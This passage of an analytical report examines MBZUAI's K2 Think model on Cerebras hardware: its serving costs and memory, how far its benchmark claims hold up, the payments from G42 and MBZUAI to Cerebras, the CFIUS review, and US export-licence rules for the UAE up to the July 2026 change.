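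The figures of 2,000 tokens per second and a tenfold advantage both come from organisations that launched the service together. The best outside evidence is about Cerebras hardware in general. Xie and colleagues consider its speeds of thousands of tokens per second per user to be faster than the GPUs they test can reach. This makes 2,000 plausible for a 32-billion-parameter model but does not confirm the tenfold advantage.

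The comparison also leaves out cost. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one CS-3 and its companion memory server cost about $450,000. They treat one wafer as comparable in cost to 16 Nvidia GPUs, or about $1 million of hardware. The GPUs are slower for each user but can serve far more users at once, mainly because they have more memory.

Four Cerebras wafers would have much less room than eight GPUs for the data K2 Think V2 stores as it writes. For every earlier token, the model keeps two sets of numbers per layer so that it does not have to calculate them again. With K2-V2's 80 layers, this takes about 328 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, or 21 gigabytes for an answer of 64,000 tokens. The model itself takes up 140 gigabytes. Four wafers would have 36 gigabytes left, which is not enough for two such answers, while eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes each would have room for about 100.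 Cerebras can add wafers, which costs money, or move some of the stored numbers to external memory, which is slow.

Cerebras has withdrawn two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, from its public service. Xie and colleagues suspect the models were too expensive to run.

### How far the benchmark scores depend on extra computing

Fast inference also contributed to K2 Think's published accuracy. In the full system, a separate model first writes a plan. K2 Think then writes three answers, and another model compares them in pairs and keeps the best. On problems from one Harvard–MIT mathematics contest, each answer averages 27,000 tokens, so the system generates about 81,000 tokens per problem.

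At the launch, MBZUAI (2025) said that K2 Think "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". Cheng and colleagues' results only partly support this. K2 Think's combined mathematics score is 68.0 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. But 173 of the 263 questions come from a single test, Omni-MATH-HARD. DeepSeek did better in the other three tests, by about 1 percentage point in two and by 10 in the third.

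The lead also depends on the planning and the choice among three answers. Cheng and colleagues publish separate scores for the model without these aids. Weighted by the number of questions, those scores average 63.6 per cent, slightly below DeepSeek's and further below the 67.2 per cent of GPT-OSS 120B. K2 Think is still strong for its size, but the headline results compare a system that uses several models and three attempts with models answering on their own.

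The coding results also contain an error. Cheng and colleagues write that K2 Think scored 64.0 per cent on the LiveCodeBench test and GPT-OSS 20B scored 42.2, but their table gives GPT-OSS 20B 73.2 per cent, which puts the smaller model well ahead.

IFM later changed the reinforcement learning data for K2 Think V2. MBZUAI says the improvements included removing training questions that also appear in important benchmarks. If the earlier dataset contained such questions, some of the first K2 Think's scores may be too high. MBZUAI also had an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, evaluate V2. In the firm's tests, V2 scored four points higher than K2-V2 on a combined index, which is a more reliable sign of progress than the launch comparisons for the first version.

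### Where K2 Think runs

Cerebras announced in September 2025 that K2 Think was running on its Inference Cloud "in collaboration with G42". The announcement does not name a data centre or country. K2 Think may not be running at one of the known Condor Galaxy sites, because Cerebras also has other facilities, such as one in Oklahoma City that Xie and colleagues describe.

Whether V2 runs on Cerebras hardware is less certain. Cerebras was a partner in the release, but MBZUAI did not give the model's speed or serving hardware in the announcement. Cerebras's product page for K2 Think has a 2026 copyright notice and still describes the 32-billion-parameter version. V2's size alone would not rule this out, since the equally large Jais 2 runs on Cerebras machines.

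V2 can run on ordinary GPUs instead of Cerebras systems. MBZUAI's download page for the model includes instructions for this, so anyone with enough GPUs can host it, though probably at a much lower speed for each user.

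## Who paid for the machines, where they stand and what US licences allow

G42 and MBZUAI spent at least $685 million with Cerebras in 2024 and 2025, about 86 per cent of the company's revenue over the two years. G42 was the main buyer in 2024, and MBZUAI overtook it in 2025. The figures below come from Cerebras's May 2026 prospectus or are calculated from its percentages.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
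| Cerebras's revenue | $290.3 million | $510.0 million |
| From G42 | $247 million (85 per cent) | $122 million (24 per cent) |
| From MBZUAI | Under 10 per cent | $316 million (62 per cent) |
| Billed in the United States | $282.7 million | $187.6 million |
| Billed in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | $7.6 million | $322.2 million |

Cerebras was a small company before these orders. Its revenue for 2023 was $78.7 million, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*.

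### What MBZUAI bought and where it may be

MBZUAI's purchases from Cerebras were mostly computers. Cerebras's hardware sales rose by $146.5 million in 2025, to $358.4 million, mainly because of the university's demand for "on-premises" systems, according to the company. Cerebras counts a sale only when the customer takes control of the machine, which can happen at shipment, on delivery or after acceptance tests. The 2025 revenue therefore covers only machines that had at least been shipped.

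The prospectus doesn't give the number of systems sold, but its cost figures suggest a rough maximum. Cerebras spent $204.7 million on the hardware it sold in 2025. At Xie and colleagues' estimate of $450,000 in parts per system, that would cover about 450 systems across all customers. The true number is probably lower, because the cost figure also includes shipping, staff and warranty repairs. Even 300 systems would be more than the 192 in the three Condor Galaxy machines.

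The machines' location is harder to establish because Cerebras breaks down its revenue by billing address. It must have billed at least $128 million of MBZUAI's purchases to an address in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, because all other customers together spent too little to account for the region's total. MBZUAI's purchases came to $316 million and the region's revenue to $322 million, so Cerebras probably billed nearly all of the university's purchases in Abu Dhabi. In 2024, by contrast, it billed G42 almost entirely in the United States.

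MBZUAI's machines could be on its own premises or in a data centre leased by Cerebras, and an invoice addressed to Abu Dhabi doesn't show which. Cerebras manages some clusters on customers' premises and also manages customer-owned equipment in data centres it leases. In May 2026, all of those leased data centres were in the United States and Canada. The evidence about future machines is clearer. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi based G42 taps out of Cerebras* reports that Cerebras planned to install up to 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi.

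The two customers also helped to finance production by paying Cerebras substantial sums in advance, which reduced its need for other capital. Under some of these arrangements, Cerebras passes the deposit to its own suppliers. If the customer then places no order, the customer can reclaim whatever Cerebras has not spent and take over the rights to the parts. MBZUAI also bought on credit, and at the end of 2025 it accounted for 78 per cent of what customers owed Cerebras. These accounts show that the university was the buyer but not where its money came from.

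The Emirati customers will matter less to Cerebras now that OpenAI has signed a multi-year contract worth more than $20 billion, over 40 times what G42 and MBZUAI together spent in 2025.

### G42's attempt to buy into Cerebras

G42 was also a shareholder in Cerebras. Through an affiliate, it paid $40 million for 1 per cent of the company in 2021. In May 2024 it agreed to buy a further 22.9 million shares for $335 million, or $14.66 each. The agreement also allowed G42 to acquire more shares at a 17.5 per cent discount if it bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services from Cerebras.

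The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review purchases of this kind for risks to national security. Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of the planned purchase in July 2024. In September they changed it to non-voting shares, but the review continued. Reuters' *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported in late March 2025 that the review was still delaying Cerebras's stock market listing because of worries about G42's links to China. One concern was G42's past relationship with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, according to EnterpriseAM, although G42 had already signed a security agreement with the US government to end that relationship and sell its Chinese investments.

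Days later Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee. Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) described this in its headline as US approval. According to the prospectus, however, CFIUS let the companies withdraw their notice on 27 March 2025 on the basis of an agreement in principle. Under its terms, G42 would leave the existing share agreement, any new purchase would be for non-voting shares, and the companies' commercial contract would no longer fix prices or volumes.

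G42 never completed the purchase. The deadline passed on 15 April, the option for discounted shares ended, and the companies also cancelled the commercial contract. MBZUAI became the main buyer in the same year, which may or may not be connected. By late 2025, Semafor had reported that G42 had also given up its existing stake.

G42 became a shareholder again through two warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, that Cerebras issued in December 2025 and April 2026. G42 used both at once to buy 3.5 million non-voting shares at one cent each. It paid about $35,000 for shares worth $650 million at the May 2026 offer price of $185. Cerebras records warrants for customers as a reduction in revenue, so they are in effect a discount on computers. G42's new holding is roughly 1.6 per cent of the company, so it benefits if Cerebras does well, but without votes it has no say in whom Cerebras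 supplies.

### Licences up to the summer of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which advanced chips may leave the country. It sorts other countries into lettered groups with different rules, and the UAE was in D:4, the group for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. In October 2023 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to that group, and Cerebras says the requirement covers certain components of its products. Cerebras obtained a licence to sell its CS-2 in the UAE before it first tried to go public, in 2024.

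In January 2025 BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. On 13 May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the framework. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS applied it only to certain country groups, including D:4, and to companies with headquarters or parents in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The rules for the UAE therefore remained much as they were in 2023.

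In the same month, the US and UAE governments reached a technology cooperation agreement covering AI and semiconductors. It did not immediately lead to chip deliveries. Months later, Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* reported that the rules for exporting the newest chips to G42 were still undefined, which frustrated Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman.

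The first large approval came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish those requirements, but said BIS would monitor compliance continuously. Even if each GB300 were no faster than an H200, 35,000 of them could in theory repeat the estimated ten weeks of training for MBZUAI's K2-V2 in under a week.

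The November approval names G42 but not MBZUAI. The clearest evidence of permission for the university is in Cerebras's May 2026 prospectus, which reports licences to export the CS-2, CS-3 and CS-4 to both organisations in the UAE. Cerebras no longer makes the CS-2, so that licence is of little further use for new machines. The CS-4 licence is more valuable because it covers a computer that Cerebras has not yet released.

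These licences require Cerebras and its customers to prevent anyone from diverting or misusing the technology. If either breaks the conditions, BIS can revoke a licence, even after Cerebras has built the machines. A revocation would stop deliveries but would not switch off computers already in Abu Dhabi. But those computers still need repairs and software updates, and Cerebras warns that stricter export controls could prevent it from meeting its warranty and service obligations.

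### The July 2026 rule

BIS relaxed the system on 10 July 2026. It took the UAE out of group D:4 and put it in A:5, a group with much easier access to US technology. That alone would have ended the licence requirement for chips in practice, so BIS wrote the UAE into the regulations by name to keep it. The exceptions are in a new list called Supplement No. 8. A shipment needs no licence if its final recipient and all its end users are on the list. The text of the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), approves three kinds of recipient:

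| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies | Yes | Yes | Not state-owned corporations, or agencies' contractors and grantees |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |

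The third column refers to Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that covers military items, some satellites and security equipment such as thermal cameras. Separate bans on particular uses and users still apply to approved chips. BIS expects the rule to save about 50 licence applications a year, though a single application can cover thousands of chips.

The approval of G42 and Core42 has an unusual condition. In its explanation of the rule, BIS says they must apply again to stay on the list if they fail to "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a law firm's summary by Egan, Leiter and colleagues, gives the date as 10 April, but the rule gives 6 April in both the explanation and the list itself. BIS does not define a US company for this purpose, so the condition could mean a new headquarters, a new place of registration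 or new owners. The note in the list is stricter than the explanation. Under the note, the approval lapses automatically unless BIS acts, so becoming US companies might not be enough by itself.

Any company in the UAE may ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Egan and colleagues note that companies on the list also have to make fewer compulsory filings to CFIUS when they invest in American businesses. For G42, that would ease the kind of scrutiny that held up its Cerebras purchase.

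### Does MBZUAI qualify?

MBZUAI is not on the list by name. It could still qualify as a government agency, but BIS gives the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces as examples and does not say whether bodies of a single emirate, such as Abu Dhabi, count. The Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi reconstituted the university's board in 2025, which suggests that it is a public institution, but a public institution can also be a state-owned corporation or a grantee, and the rule excludes both. Unless BIS decides otherwise, an exporter would be safer treating MBZUAI as unlisted and shipping under a licence.

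G42's approval does not obviously help the university either. BIS included all subsidiaries of the eight American companies but listed only one for G42, G42 Cloud Technology. MBZUAI is a related party in Cerebras's accounts, but that does not make it part of G42 for export purposes. The licence requirement also applies to transfers within the UAE, so if G42 imported a machine and handed it to the university, MBZUAI would become the end user and need its own permission.

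The rules are less clear about renting chips. MBZUAI trains models on Core42's cloud, and Core42 can import chips for that cloud without a licence until April 2027. US regulations define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. A cloud customer uses the chips but never receives them, so Core42 can argue that it is the only end user. If BIS accepts that argument, MBZUAI can use new chips in Abu Dhabi that it would need a licence to import itself.

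### Using a computer in California from Abu Dhabi

The same distinction explains why Condor Galaxy could train Emirati models before the UAE had easy access to chips. Export law applies when an item leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes hands within one. When researchers in Abu Dhabi start a training run on Condor Galaxy, they send instructions and data and get a model back, but the hardware stays in the United States. G42 could therefore own and use these machines without an export licence.

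Two proposals would narrow this gap. In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers. Some providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, but the rule would not require permission for each run. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would go further by extending export controls to remote use of controlled hardware by people abroad. In May 2026 Cerebras was still monitoring both as possible changes, and warned that the bill could affect access to its computers. If the bill became law, the US government could require a licence for work that MBZUAI and G42 have been able to do in California without one.

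### Diversion to China, and dependence on Washington

American critics of exports to the UAE worry that chips could be resold to Chinese buyers, or that Chinese companies could use chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, much as Abu Dhabi has used computers in California. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports the second worry among critics of the July rule, who think G42's computing power could end up being rented to Beijing.

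Politicians of both American parties have raised the issue. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, said in 2024 that he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", as NBC Miami reported. After the July rule, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its national security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) describes another controversy over the rule. BIS had promised to look favourably on chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had earlier made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family.

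Supporters of the exports reply that the US can manage the danger. Feldman told Semafor that "practical solutions" could reduce the risk of chips reaching China, and that it was "very much in the US interest" to supply the Gulf. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Both men run companies that gain from the trade. BIS, which is more independent, keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the local authorities, but it acknowledges that smugglers could exploit the country's transport links. These checks address the risk of resale better than the risk of rental, because an inspector can count machines in a building more easily than he can find out who is using them from abroad.

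The same safeguards leave the Emirati side dependent on US decisions. Cerebras makes a commercial version of this argument in its prospectus, warning that licences may be temporary, limited in quantity or too burdensome for customers to accept, and that such limits could drive buyers to suppliers in China, Europe and Israel. The July rule eased some of these limits but also showed how much discretion Washington has. It took effect four days before its official publication, without public consultation, and BIS could tighten the rules again in the same way. G42 must also change its nationality or reapply to keep its approval.

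Licences are useful against diversion because Washington can withdraw them, but that power also makes the UAE dependent on Washington's judgement. Better monitoring might persuade Washington to use the power less often, but it would not end that dependence.

### The 2026 war

The war with Iran has affected both the legal and the physical position of the UAE's computers. American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, and BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in that operation among its reasons for the July rule. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the looser rules to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran.

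Cerebras told investors in May 2026 that the war in the region could expose infrastructure and operations around G42 and MBZUAI to "heightened risk". The Condor Galaxy machines are far from the fighting, but the 40 megawatts of capacity that Cerebras planned for Abu Dhabi would be within range.
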